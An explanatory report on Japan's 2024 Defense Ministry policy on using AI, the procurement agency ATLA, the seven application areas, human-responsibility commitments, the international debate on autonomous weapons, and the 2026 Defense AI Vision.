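# Japan's 2024 Defense Ministry Policy on Using AI and the Role of Its Procurement Agency, ATLA

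## What the 2024 policy is and where it came from

The Basic Policy on Promoting the Utilization of AI was the first document to set out what Japan's Ministry of Defense as a whole wants artificial intelligence to do and on what conditions. Defense Minister Minoru Kihara announced it on 2 July 2024. The ministry chose seven areas of work for AI, from detecting targets to office paperwork, stated that AI only supports human judgment, and promised separate rules for research on AI-equipped military equipment. Those rules came in June 2025. The ministry published a successor document, the Defense AI Vision, on 27 November 2026.

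### The ministry, the Self-Defense Forces and ATLA

Japan's armed forces are the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), which the Ministry of Defense administers. Japan has kept no ordinary army, navy or air force since the Second World War, and the SDF's ground, maritime and air services exist only to defend the country. One of 2026's new laws reorganises the air service as an air and space service, Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said at a press conference on 28 July 2026, which the ministry published as *防衛大臣記者会見* (2026).

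The Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency (ATLA) is the part of the ministry that researches, develops and buys equipment. The government created it on 1 October 2015 by merging the ministry's research institute, its procurement office and the equipment sections of the internal bureaus and the service staffs. ATLA answers to the defense minister but has its own commissioner and is separate from the internal bureaus, which write policy. Roughly, the services say what they need, the bureaus fit those needs into plans and budgets, and ATLA develops the equipment or contracts for it.

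AI involves more than one part of this arrangement. In *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), the Japanese text of the Basic Policy, Japan's Ministry of Defense gives the lead on data management to the head of an internal bureau, the Bureau of Defense Buildup Planning, and a division of the same bureau runs the AI courses for SDF members. The ministry names ATLA only once, as one of the many bodies that had each built their own information systems. But a whole section of the policy covers research and development of equipment that uses AI, which is ATLA's area of work.

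ATLA may soon be reorganised. According to *日本防卫大臣* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, Koizumi announced on 23 October 2026 a reorganisation of Japan's defence research bodies around military functions, instead of the current split by type of equipment, such as ships and aircraft systems. The article does not name ATLA, but the split it describes is the one between ATLA's own research centres.

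### Why the ministry wrote a policy

The instruction to use AI predates the policy. On 16 December 2022 the cabinet approved the National Security Strategy; the National Defense Strategy, which sets out how Japan means to defend itself; and the Defense Buildup Program, which turns that strategy into plans for forces and equipment. According to the Basic Policy, the last two documents called for AI in three areas: unmanned aircraft, vehicles, ships and submersibles; command and control and the handling of information; and research on technology that helps commanders decide.

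By 2024, the ministry was already using or developing AI for translation, cybersecurity, decision support, target detection, information warfare, supply and maintenance, and unmanned assets. It had been buying outside advice on AI adoption since fiscal 2020 and hiring AI and data analysts from the private sector since fiscal 2021, but it began building the data infrastructure for training AI only in fiscal 2023. So the Basic Policy was an attempt to give one direction to projects that different parts of the organisation had started separately.

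The argument for the policy was based on two problems from the National Defense Strategy. Warfare was changing, and Japan's ability to cope with the new ways of fighting had become a major question for its future forces. The country's population was also ageing and shrinking, so the SDF had to make better use of the people it had. Kihara described both problems in almost the same terms when he presented the policy. According to the English transcript, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara* (2024), he cited AI that supports commanders' decisions and asymmetric attacks through cyberspace as examples of the new warfare, and said that AI and cyber technologies could help overcome both problems. He also released a strategy for recruiting and training cyber personnel the same day.

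The claim about personnel has since become firmer. In *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026), a briefing of 8 June 2026, the ministry called a reduction in SDF personnel "unavoidable" in the medium to long term because the population eligible for recruitment is falling. If 观察者网 reported him correctly, Koizumi said in October that the SDF would have about 40,000 fewer members by 2035 and about 90,000 fewer by 2045. The expected decline gives the SDF a reason to automate regardless of what its rivals do.

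The ministry's other reason was other countries' work on military AI. It pointed to ASTARTE (Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution), an American programme exploring the use of AI in command and control to combine large amounts of data from many different systems and help people understand a situation and make decisions. China, which has declared the aim of making its armed forces "intelligent", was reportedly using AI to strengthen its unmanned assets. The ministry also cited reports that the United States, China and Russia were all considering drone combat, tools that lay out options for a commander, and displays that make data from many sensors easier to read.

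Most of this was second-hand, and the ministry hedged it with phrases such as "it is said" and "some have pointed out". It is evidence that other countries were trying to gain an advantage, but much weaker evidence that any had succeeded by 2024. The ministry had more evidence two years later. On 4 September 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*, it cited an analysis of the conflict between the American-Israeli side and Iran to argue that combining large numbers of drones with AI had become an established way of fighting. It also said the SDF must not fall behind the American military, its ally, in how fast it makes decisions.

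### Three parts and three purposes

The Basic Policy has a summary followed by 28 pages of text. Part 1 covers the background, the purposes and the definition of AI. Part 2 covers what AI can and cannot do, where the ministry will use it and how it will handle the risks. Part 3 gives the most space to practical measures, covering data, staff, research and development, work with universities and foreign partners, international rule-making, and generative AI. In a short slide summary, also titled *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), the ministry labels the parts Ends, Ways and Means.

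"Ends" is a slightly odd label, because Part 1 gives the purposes of having a policy rather than military goals. The ministry sets no targets under these purposes for what AI should achieve.

The first purpose is internal. A common direction should make separate projects consistent with one another and help the three services share data and skilled staff, both of which the ministry has too little of. Data matter because a machine-learning model loses accuracy when the data it is used on differ from the data it was trained on, a problem known as domain shift. A model trained to recognise ships in commercial photographs, for example, may do badly on infrared images from a patrol aircraft. Good software is therefore of limited use to the ministry without data from its own sensors and people who can retrain the model as conditions change.

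The second purpose is to help the Japanese public and other countries' defence authorities understand how the ministry thinks about AI. The ministry expects this to make its work easier for the public to accept and to help those authorities cooperate with it.

The third is aimed at companies and research institutions. If they can predict what the ministry will want, they can plan for it, and cooperation should run more smoothly. This matters more in Japan than it might elsewhere because Japanese society, especially its universities, long hesitated to work on technology with military uses, and that reluctance has only recently begun to weaken. As the ministry acknowledges, most AI innovation happens in the private sector, and it would be unrealistic for SDF members to do all the AI work themselves.

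A clear published policy can by itself do a fair amount for the second and third purposes, but the first is harder to achieve. Services that have built their own systems for years will not start sharing data just because of a written policy. In the section on data, the ministry conceded that it would not be enough to write the measures into the policy and leave them to the voluntary effort of individual members, and that the organisation needed an "engine" to push them through. The ministry chose its existing structure for digital administration, under the Bureau of Defense Buildup Planning, for this role.

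### What counts as AI

The ministry acknowledges that the term "AI" has no clear definition. It loosely describes AI as aiming at accurate, advanced inference over large amounts of data. Because quite different kinds of software could fit that description, the ministry narrows the term in the Basic Policy to systems that use machine learning, including generative AI.

The ministry describes machine learning as technology by which a computer finds rules and knowledge for itself in large amounts of numbers, text, images or sound. Older, rule-based software follows explicit rules and conditions that people have written. For example, a rule-based program might raise an alarm whenever an aircraft crosses a given line at a given speed, while a machine learning program might work out from thousands of past radar tracks which ones look unusual.

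The ministry left out older, rule-based software because it wanted a policy on the problems that machine learning introduced. Machine learning can handle more complex tasks, but skewed training data can produce skewed results, and someone has to manage the data properly. The definition is also fairly loose, since the ministry says only that it has machine learning "in mind", which falls short of a legal boundary.

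As a side effect, the definition depends on where a system's rules come from, not on how much the system may do without a person. The Basic Policy covers an office translation tool but would not cover a ship's gun that fires automatically on hand-written rules. It is therefore an incomplete guide to Japan's position on autonomous weapons in general.

### One document, several English names

The Japanese title translates almost word for word as "Ministry of Defense Basic Policy on Promoting the Utilization of AI". The English transcript of Kihara's press conference, a provisional translation by an outside company, uses this name. Other English texts call it the "MOD Artificial Intelligence Strategy", and Yamaguchi (2026), writing on AI in the SDF, calls it the "Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy". All three names refer to the same July 2024 document. "Basic policy" is the better description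 because the document contains none of the budgets or deadlines that readers may expect from a strategy.

The Basic Policy is the ministry's own document, not a law or a cabinet decision. The cabinet did approve the three documents of December 2022. The policy closes with the ministry's hope that it will serve as a "compass".

### From the Basic Policy to the Defense AI Vision

In Part 3, the ministry said it would write its own guideline to make Japan's international commitments on the military use of AI concrete for research and development, but it set no date. It issued the guideline in June 2025. The guideline deals with using AI responsibly when the ministry researches and develops defense systems that contain it, and Yamaguchi shortens its long English title to "Responsible AI Application Guideline". Like the Basic Policy, this R&D Guideline is a ministry document, but it is much narrower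 and covers only how the ministry develops equipment that contains AI.

By the summer of 2026 the government was rewriting the 2022 strategy documents that the Basic Policy had taken its arguments from. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), the ministry wrote that conditions at home and abroad had changed faster, and in more complex ways, than those documents assumed. It listed AI first among nine priorities. On 15 November Koizumi told reporters that the Basic Policy would be updated too. Because AI changes rapidly, he said, "We will not hesitate to make a necessary revision" (Jiji Press, *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov*, 2026). The Basic Policy had come out a year and a half after the 2022 strategy, but the Vision came out before the government had finished the year-end revision of the strategy documents.

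The ministry organises the Vision around three "shifts". It wants to turn information into decisions and action quickly, to have humans command and bear responsibility, and to choose its AI systems for itself and keep improving them. *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), a Kyodo News report published by The Straits Times, gives the same three aims and adds that Japan wants its AI systems to work with its allies' systems while it keeps its own power to make decisions and manage critical data.

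The larger change is that the Vision is more ambitious. In 2024 the ministry told its staff to identify a problem first and then ask whether AI could help. The Vision, as quoted in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか* (小島, 2026), describes moving beyond individual uses of AI to a stage where AI changes how Japan uses its defence power. 小島, a journalist who writes on technology and regulation, finds the 2024 policy somewhat restrained and the Vision much more willing to press ahead. He also suspects that money played a part, though he poses this as a question. Late in November Kyodo reported that the government was moving to cut defence spending to a little under 60 trillion yen for the five years from fiscal 2027, when the ministry had estimated a need for 70 to 80 trillion. The Vision also includes a line about getting more effect out of limited people, time and budget.

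Most likely, the Vision is now the ministry's current statement on AI, and the Basic Policy survives as the source of its main ideas. Kyodo calls the Vision a revision of the Basic Policy and refers to the 2024 text as the "previous policy". Jiji wrote beforehand that the ministry would update the old policy to create the new guidelines. The fullest account, *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026) from the Japanese online news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the ministry says in the opening of the Vision that it inherits and develops the earlier ideas on human involvement, data, staff and responsible use. None of the three reports mentions a repeal, and it remains unclear whether the ministry has formally withdrawn the 2024 text.

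The R&D Guideline, which grew out of a promise in the Basic Policy, is more pressing for ATLA. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Vision leaves legal compliance and responsible use of equipment containing AI to the "relevant rules". This seems to mean the R&D Guideline, so ATLA's projects probably face the same checks as before.

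## How the policy chooses where to use AI

The ministry based its method for choosing AI projects on two limits it saw in the technology in 2024. A model learns from past data, so its answers become less useful when a situation has no precedent. It also cannot take in everything going on around its users and work out what their problem is. The ministry therefore made it a rule in the Basic Policy to start with the problem, and warned staff against treating the use of AI as a goal in itself.

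### The four-part test

Once people have found a problem, a task suits AI if it meets four conditions:

1. People can specify the problem.
2. A right answer exists, or at least one that appears right.
3. One of AI's functions can solve the problem.
4. The ministry can get enough training data of good enough quality.

For the third condition, the ministry groups AI's functions into five types, a division it says is for convenience. Classification sorts inputs into categories, such as kinds of ship. Anomaly detection finds departures from the usual pattern. Regression predicts a number, and the ministry's example is estimating a shop product's sales from the season, temperature and weather. Language processing handles text, as in translation. Action optimization finds the course of action that earns the highest total reward over time.

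That last function uses reinforcement learning, which is an exception to the data condition because the program produces its own training data. It tries out actions in an environment and receives rewards for the ones that work. A drone's control software, for instance, could learn in a flight simulator without anyone first collecting records of thousands of real flights. This mostly shifts the difficulty to building a simulator that resembles real flight closely enough.

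Two invented cases illustrate the test. In the first, which passes, a maintenance unit wants to forecast how many hydraulic pumps a helicopter squadron will need next quarter. The unit can state the problem exactly and can later check the forecast against the number of pumps the squadron used. This is a regression task, and past supply and repair records can serve as training data if the unit has kept them consistently.

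Suppose a staff officer wants to know whether a foreign government will back down in a kind of crisis that has never happened. The officer can specify the question and will eventually learn the answer, but there are no comparable crises to learn from, and none of the five functions makes up for that. The task fails, but a smaller one, using AI to translate and sort the government's statements, would probably pass.

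The test is a rule of thumb, because the ministry sets no threshold for "enough" data and names nobody who must apply it before a project starts. To choose its seven areas, the ministry combined the test with AI projects it already had, other countries' uses of AI and the examples in the 2022 strategy documents, then sorted the results by its own duties and the SDF's missions.

That may be why command and control is on the list, even though it fits the test badly. Officers can disagree about the best course of action long after a battle, so a "right answer" is hard to define. The ministry also expects real data on the movements of large forces to be hard to obtain, and suggests generating simulated data in a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of real conditions. A model trained that way would learn to win in the simulation, which may not help in a real war.

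### The seven areas

*Target detection and identification* starts from radar tracks, satellite images and aerial photographs. SDF members have done this work by hand, but better sensors now produce far more material than they can go through. AI would find and identify likely targets for them faster. The ministry also wants edge computing, which processes data at or near the sensor instead of sending all of it to a central computer. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the ministry proposed demonstrating a similar approach in orbit, where AI on a satellite would combine information and the satellite would exchange data with long-range missiles.

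For *intelligence collection and analysis*, the inputs also include web pages, social media posts and radio signals. AI gathers this material automatically and makes a first assessment for analysts. The ministry has a 329 million yen contract with the Japanese start-up Sakana AI to study and try out AI for comprehensive analysis work, according to the business blogger 今泉 (2026), in *防衛プライム8社は「下請け転落」をどう防ぐか？*. This contract seems to belong in this category.

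*Command and control* uses the results of both. AI derives possible courses of action from the analysed surveillance data and presents them to a commander, who decides. AI is also meant to improve targeting. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries has been designing and building command-and-control software for Japan's long-range missile capability since fiscal 2024, according to *「敵基地攻撃」にＡＩ活用* (2026), an article in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. The article cites an April 2026 report by a ministry advisory board.

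In *logistics*, AI turns supply data and records of broken parts into transport plans and forecasts of demand and repairs, which supply and maintenance staff use to keep more equipment working. Planning warship engine overhauls is a good candidate for AI, and it came up at a public review of ministry spending on 20 June 2025, recorded in *防衛省行政事業レビュー公開プロセス 議事録* (2025). An overhaul takes four to ten months, so the navy swaps in a spare engine. The navy has used running data to lengthen the intervals between overhauls, which saved about 18.6 billion yen from fiscal 2002 to 2024. Several outside experts suggested using AI to predict wear and draft the overhaul schedule. The ATLA official in charge of ships promised to look into it, and admitted that people at every meeting ask whether the ministry is moving too slowly on AI.

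With *unmanned assets*, AI controls the craft and helps determine what it does next, so that it can operate more independently or alongside crewed equipment. ATLA has its own research projects on this. The SDF has also been buying and testing drones. It received two types in March 2025 and tested small cargo drones between land and ships that July, according to the ministry's *令和８年度予算の概要* (2026). The ministry's March briefing, *防衛力の変革の方向性②* (2026), puts spending on unmanned assets in the fiscal 2026 budget at 100.1 billion yen. That figure covers whole aircraft and vessels, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI. The ministry plans to complete SHIELD, a layered coastal defence of unmanned craft, during fiscal 2027.

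In *cybersecurity*, AI can learn how users and programs normally behave on a network and alert defenders to anything unusual. The ministry must also protect its own AI, because an attacker who tampered with training images might, for example, train a detector to overlook one type of ship. For fiscal 2027 the ministry requested better "threat hunting", a continuous search for intruders who may already be inside its networks. AI anomaly detection would suit this work, but the ministry lists threat hunting as a cyber project and does not mention AI.

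*Office work* is the least military area and the easiest to measure. AI drafts or translates documents and staff check them, which should leave people more time for creative work, complex reasoning and matters that require empathy. The ATLA official at the 2025 review said the team had just used AI for the first time to prepare questions and answers for the session. In *防衛大臣冒頭御発言* (2026), Koizumi described a ministry team tasked with bringing AI and other digital tools into daily work and reducing the load on staff.

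The seven areas are priorities, but the ministry says explicitly that AI use is not limited to them. It says staff should try AI on any problem it might solve, even one outside these areas.

In the Defense AI Vision the ministry kept the number seven but redrew the areas, as 日本時事新聞 describes:

| Basic Policy, 2024 | Defense AI Vision, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Target detection and identification; intelligence collection and analysis | Information analysis |
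| Command and control | Command and control |
| Unmanned assets | Drones and robots that keep people out of dangerous places |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber defence and the protection of AI itself |
| Logistics | Logistics |
| Office work | Office work |
| (no separate area) | Training, and multilingual coordination in international activities |

The ministry now wants to connect the areas, which matters more than the new labels. It wants information to lead to a person's decision, then to action by a unit and supplies from the rear, without interruption at organisational boundaries. It also wants fallback methods for drones and logistics when communications fail or the AI is unavailable.

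The 2024 test may need an update for AI agents, which the ministry now expects to use. These agents connect to several systems and carry out a series of tasks within limits that people set. An agent that forecasts a shortage, orders parts and books a lorry performs several functions, and its work has no single right answer. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ministry restates the problem-first principle in the Vision, but mentions no new version of the four conditions.

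### Data, staff and leadership

None of this works well if each service stores its data in a form the others cannot read. In 2024 the ministry planned to find out what data it held, tag data when staff created it, and list it in a catalogue. It would then decide which data the services needed to share and set common formats for that data.

The Joint Staff and the three services are moving the systems they each built into a shared cloud, one at a time, as each system comes up for replacement. The ministry wants to use the move to standardise the data and decide who may see what. This is economical, but the data will not be complete until the last system is replaced.

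Models also need regular retraining, which the ministry plans to do in a cycle. A system in use collects new data, which goes into a "data lake" in raw form. Staff clean and label the data and put it in a "data warehouse". They then retrain the model on separate servers and send the new version back to the units. In every round, people must label the data and check that it has not become skewed and that no attacker has altered it.

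The first step appears to be unfinished. According to 日本時事新聞, the ministry made compiling an inventory of its data a top early priority in the Vision, which suggests that it still lacked a full list two years after the Basic Policy. For each dataset, it wants to record the contents, the person responsible, the location, the security level, how often the data changes and the conditions of use.

The ministry distinguishes several kinds of staff. Ordinary users need only the basics, such as knowing that a chatbot can make things up. Data specialists prepare material, AI engineers adapt models, and project leaders run a project from planning to evaluation. The ministry offers basic, intermediate and practical courses, with programming in languages such as Python for the more technical staff. It hopes project leaders will take what they have learned to their next unit.

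The ministry also relies on outside advisers and specialists hired from companies. It generally cannot employ foreign nationals as officials, but it can get their advice through a contractor. The Vision adds "forward deployed engineers", who work between the technical staff and the units that use a system. The ministry also wants to stop people from avoiding AI merely because they are unsure whether the rules allow it.

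The 2024 arrangement in effect made the head of the Bureau of Defense Buildup Planning the chief data officer. An office in the bureau's cyber division plans data measures for the whole ministry, and the team responsible for each system carries them out. A separate committee on AI shares lessons between projects.

Under the Vision, the ministry's digital chief also becomes chief AI officer and chief data officer. Having one person responsible for all three areas should help when a project needs data that another part of the ministry controls. However, the arrangement is part-time, and the ministry has yet to define the supporting organisation and its powers. The Vision contains no budgets or delivery dates, but an implementation plan will set out a person in charge, a schedule, resources and measures of success for each priority project.

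### The 2025 review of the AI adoption program

The June 2025 review also covered the ministry's AI adoption program, which pays for the outside advisers and for training courses by outside providers. The ministry's slides for the session, *ＡＩ導入推進* (2025), give the program's budget as 118 million yen for fiscal 2025. This is a small fraction of the ministry's total AI-related spending, which Yukiko Ito, one of the experts, gave as 90.6 billion yen in fiscal 2023, 85.0 billion in 2024 and 54.7 billion in 2025. These figures count the value of contracts signed each year, so the fall does not necessarily mean the ministry was doing less.

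The experts supported the program's purpose but questioned its size and its measures of success. The ministry counted how often it received advice, how many AI projects it carried out and how many people took courses, and asked trainees whether their skills had improved. Seiko Shirasaka pointed out that projects of little use can raise such counts. The ministry counted 30 AI projects in fiscal 2022, 49 in 2023, 39 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, which does not suggest rapid expansion. Ito wanted to know how much staff time and money AI had saved.

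Mana Nakazora said the budget was comparable to what a private company might spend on training, and was too little to produce top specialists and raise everyone's basic skills at once. Ryoko Kawasawa noted that only one company had bid for the advisory contract. Yohei Kobayashi asked whether the ministry did not yet know where it needed AI, or knew but lacked the ability to build it. These problems call for different remedies. If the ministry does not know where it needs AI, outside advice is of limited use, because someone has to learn the work from the inside before they can see where AI would fit.

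The head of the cyber division, who runs the program, conceded that the ministry was still working out its measures by trial and error. It could already say which skills each cybersecurity post requires, but AI was too new for that. The official said that improvements in paperwork are easy to measure in hours saved, but improvements in how the forces fight are harder to measure. The program's results included a checklist for managing equipment research, ideas for AI functions in drones, and advice on testing a system's performance. The advisers only give advice, so the divisions that own the projects have to find out whether an idea works.

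The ministry has since accepted much of the criticism, at least in writing. In the Vision, it commits to judging success by changes in actual work, including the speed and quality of decisions, the burden on staff and total cost, rather than by the number of AI systems. But it has not yet published any numerical targets.

### The fiscal 2027 request and the dispute over direction

The central AI item in the ministry's August 2026 budget request is a decision-support system for the joint command that directs operations across the three services. It would combine data quickly, display the current situation and help select targets. The ministry also requested an "AI Orchestrator", which it calls a next-generation AI platform. 今泉 describes it as coordinating several systems. A highly secure "sovereign" cloud would hold the data, and a stronger communications network would keep command working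 under attack.

ABC News' *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* (2026) put the whole defence request at 8.9 trillion yen and reported that officials expected it to rise significantly. The ministry left out the price of items that depend on the government's new strategy documents and will settle those prices later in the budget process.

Specialists mostly criticize Japan for moving too slowly. At the 2025 review, Kazuto Suzuki argued that armies in Ukraine and Israel were already gaining experience and data that Japan lacked, and that a year was enough to make AI training out of date. In *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）*, the ministry's advisory Defense Science and Technology Board (2026) also called for faster adoption, pointing to the American military's shift to AI-based operations. The board does not speak for the ministry, but according to Akahata, the ministry itself told an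 internal meeting on 3 August 2026 that its use of AI was still developing compared with America's, and that the gap could hamper joint work.

The ministry wants to use existing foreign technology so that it can set up the joint command's system early, and to strengthen Japanese technology at the same time. Akahata expects that the ministry will probably choose American AI. It objects that faster attack decisions make war more brutal, and that sharing AI with the American military could draw the SDF into the American chain of command. As an example, it cites Maven, an American system that a US official says cut the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to minutes.

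Akahata's second objection is serious, even though the newspaper opposes Japan's long-range strike capability and the ministry's request says "foreign", not American. If two forces use the same software to rank targets, their choices may converge without anyone giving an order, even if they keep separate commanders. The ministry's answer is the Vision's promise of independent decisions and its statement that AI will not make the command decisions.

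The ministry also promises to avoid depending too much on any one supplier. Before buying, it will check whether it can take its data elsewhere when a contract ends, and it will compare lifetime costs as well as purchase prices. 小島 thinks this will be hard to achieve because American companies dominate the AI market. The ministry wants to keep enough expertise in Japan to evaluate, improve or replace what it buys, but does not aim to make everything there. Keeping that expertise depends on the same specialists whom the 2025 reviewers thought the ministry was spending too little to train.

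## Human responsibility and the commitments on risk

The Basic Policy says in one sentence that AI supports human judgment and that anyone using it should bear in mind the need to secure human involvement. The ministry attached no exceptions, so the sentence applies to an office translation tool as much as to a targeting display.

The ministry drew the idea from two civilian documents. In 2019 a government council described AI as an advanced tool that assists people, who decide for themselves how to use it. In April 2024 two other ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, which only advise users to consider adding human judgment instead of letting AI decide alone. This advice appears under the heading of fairness and is meant to prevent unfair treatment from AI output, so it suits a bank screening loan applications better than an officer approving an attack.

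The wording does not specify who must be involved, when, or with what power. The person could be the operator at the screen, the commander, or an official who approved the system years earlier. The 2024 sentence fits both a system that must wait for someone's approval before every action (a human "in the loop") and one that acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it (a human "on the loop").

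In its section on research and development, the ministry promises to work on AI that people can control, which is the closest it comes to requiring an off switch. The promise covers what engineers should build, but not who holds the control once a unit has the equipment.

### A commander with seconds to choose

Suppose radar picks up several fast missiles heading for an air base. An AI system shows the commander a ranked list of three possible responses. The commander has fifteen seconds to start one and picks the first on the list.

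A commander who chooses from an AI's ranked options in fifteen seconds satisfies the wording of the 2024 policy, because the AI gave support and a human decided. But nobody can check the radar data behind the ranking in that time, or find out why the AI ranked one option above another, so the commander has to either trust the AI or guess.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much, is the more likely of the two problems. It is hard to resist when the system has been right in every exercise and operators would have to explain why they rejected its advice. The Basic Policy defines the bias in a footnote and quotes the civilian remedy of taking "necessary measures", but does not specify those measures.

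Another problem is that the commander cannot choose a fourth response that the AI left off the list. The ministry quoted a civilian warning that covers this, under which organisations should watch for AI that narrows the choices people ought to have. The warning concerns "filter bubbles", in which software shows internet users only what suits their past behaviour, and the ministry perhaps did not have commanders in mind when it quoted it.

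岩田, a researcher at the ministry's own defence studies institute, argues in *ジェンダー視点から捉える軍事AIと意思決定・リーダーシップ* (2026) that armed forces using AI should keep checking whose data the AI uses, whose experience is missing and who can object to its recommendations. In the example, a radar operator who doubts the ranking needs both the standing and the time to say so.

The commander's fifteen seconds will probably get shorter, since the ministry wants to keep pace with American decisions. One remedy would be for the commander to make most of the judgment in advance, by settling which responses the AI may propose against which threats. The commander could then use the available time only to confirm that the situation matches. The 2024 policy allows this but does not require it.

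### The risks and the borrowed measures

The ministry names errors, biased training data and misuse as the main risks of AI. Elsewhere in the policy, it adds attacks on models and their data, and weak performance in conditions unlike those in the training data. It lists most of the measures separately from the risks, so the table matches them by subject.

| Risk | Measures the ministry quotes |
|---|---|
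| Errors | Make sure output is accurate enough for the task; keep logs; prepare a quick response to safety failures |
| Biased data | Manage data quality; look for bias in the training process, users' prompts and connected services; add human judgment at suitable moments |
| Misuse | Prevent harmful use outside the original purpose, as far as the organisation has control; give clear guidance on safe uses |
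| Attacks on models and data | Take security measures that are reasonable for current technology; keep up with new methods of attack |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Keep performance steady in varied situations; consider how the system would cope in unexpected ones |
| Over-reliance | Take "necessary measures"; make sure staff understand AI well enough for their work |

The ministry also quotes advice that developers should use several methods in parallel where necessary, because nobody can remove bias completely. They should also consider guardrails against dangers such as losing control of a robot connected to the AI.

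Nearly all of this comes from the AI Guidelines for Business, which the defense ministry quoted and edited. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry wrote the guidelines for everyone who uses AI in their work, including public bodies, and deliberately chose non-binding "soft law". The defense ministry called the guidelines one reference among others and said it would be wrong to apply all of their contents to defense.

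It did not say which parts fit badly. One may be the advice to document an AI system's development so that, as far as possible, a third party can verify it. This is reasonable for a hiring tool, but secrecy would rule out most third parties for a missile's target seeker, and the ministry would have to decide who could take their place.

The Basic Policy uses the original April 2024 edition of the guidelines. The latest edition dates from March 2026, so the Basic Policy's quotations don't reflect later revisions.

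The ministry's own additions are more practical than a general instruction to be robust, and they address unfamiliar conditions and errors better. Because the SDF has far less data than civilian companies do, the ministry proposed basic research into AI that can learn from small amounts of data, and exercises held specifically to collect more. It also promised to cooperate with the AI Safety Institute, which Japan set up in February 2024 to develop ways to evaluate AI safety.

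### Which commitments bind

Three commitments in the Basic Policy are firmer than the quoted advice, but they differ in legal weight.

The ministry will not research, develop or introduce equipment whose use international or domestic law forbids. It regards this as a matter of course because it holds that international humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including those that use new technology. The law would bind Japan even without the policy, but the policy adds a promise to confirm that equipment is lawful while the ministry is still developing or acquiring it.

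Japan also has "no intention" of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that are beyond human involvement. This is a statement of policy, which a later government could change without breaking any law. The ministry makes it a condition for projects in the R&D Guideline, whose English title begins *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*. The ministry adds that the condition reflects Japan's "current policy stance" and that it will consider a revision if international discussions produce new ideas Japan wants to adopt.

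The third commitment is Japan's support for the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States led. Japan was among the 46 states that had joined by November 2023, and the number had reached 58 by December 2024. The declaration has no legal force. States that endorse it agree that they should, among other things:

- review whether their military AI complies with international law;
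- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, including weapons;
- let their own defence staff audit the methods, data and design;
- train the people who use AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and resist automation bias;
- give each system well-defined uses and test it throughout its life;
- be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a deployed system off.

The declaration is more precise about human involvement than the ministry's sentence. It identifies some of the people responsible and includes the power to stop a system. But nobody can take Japan to court for falling short of it, and it sets no minimum time for a decision.

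### Japan's position on autonomous weapons

Japan set out its position most fully in a working paper on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) dated 24 May 2024, which the government wrote after the United Nations asked member states for their views. According to Arab News, the government argued that a system without human involvement might not work as intended and might unexpectedly harm civilians. It said the world should not allow such weapons to be developed or used. But it saw military benefits, including fewer human errors and less need for personnel, in autonomous weapons that leave an appropriate level of judgment to people. Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament later restated the position, stressing a "human-centric" principle and reliable, predictable systems.

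Japan preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones and wanted states to agree on them by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Government experts have discussed LAWS under that treaty since 2017. 日本時事新聞 reports that in September 2026 they agreed to describe LAWS as weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention and may cause death. The description excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and timing.

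This description shows how much room Japan's commitment leaves for interpretation. Suppose a soldier launches a drone into an area, and the drone then finds and attacks a vehicle on its own. The drone probably meets the experts' description, but a government could argue that it does not operate "completely" without human involvement because a person launched it. The scope of Japan's commitment depends on what Japan considers an appropriate level of human judgment. The description does not cover the commander in the earlier example if the option the commander chose fixes the target and time, even if the commander gave the choice little thought. Rules on autonomous weapons therefore do little to address weak human judgment of AI advice.

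The experts also agreed on measures for states, including a responsible human chain of command, limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They stated that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine, which was already Japan's view.

A conference of the treaty's members endorsed these points in November 2026 but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the experts will draft an "instrument" and report in 2028, when they will recommend whether it should be binding. The United States had argued for a non-binding text, saying states could put it into effect at once and update it as technology changes. Løvold writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and that "elaborate" replaced it in the early hours of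 the last session. Løvold favours a treaty, and the conference's final document does not name the states that objected. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome in *ICRC renews urgent call for legally binding rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Japan argues for consensus on the grounds that rules will not work unless the countries with the most advanced technology join. An October vote in a United Nations committee partly supports this. The committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, but the United States, Russia and North Korea voted against and China abstained. As 日本時事新聞 argues, a treaty without these four countries would restrict Japan's weapons but not those of its neighbours.

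Under consensus, any one of those states can block a rule indefinitely, as the November conference showed. A treaty with fewer members could still set a standard that makes such weapons harder to defend publicly. Japan has not said publicly whether the events of 2026 have changed its position, and 日本時事新聞 found no published record of what Japan's delegates said at the conference.

### What the Vision changes

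The ministry made human judgment and responsibility the first of five principles in the Defense AI Vision. In 2024 it wrote that "human involvement must be ensured", and in 2026 that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". Kyodo calls the 2026 language stronger in a comparison of the two texts carried by The Straits Times.

日本時事新聞 reports that, under the first principle, people set an AI system's purpose and the limits of its authority, follow what it is doing, supervise it and can intervene when necessary. The ministry will train both users and supervisors to resist automation bias. They should compare the AI's proposals with other information and their own expertise, and keep the ability to judge for themselves. In command and control, the ministry wants commanders to be able to see, as far as possible, the assumptions, information, confidence and limits behind a proposal.

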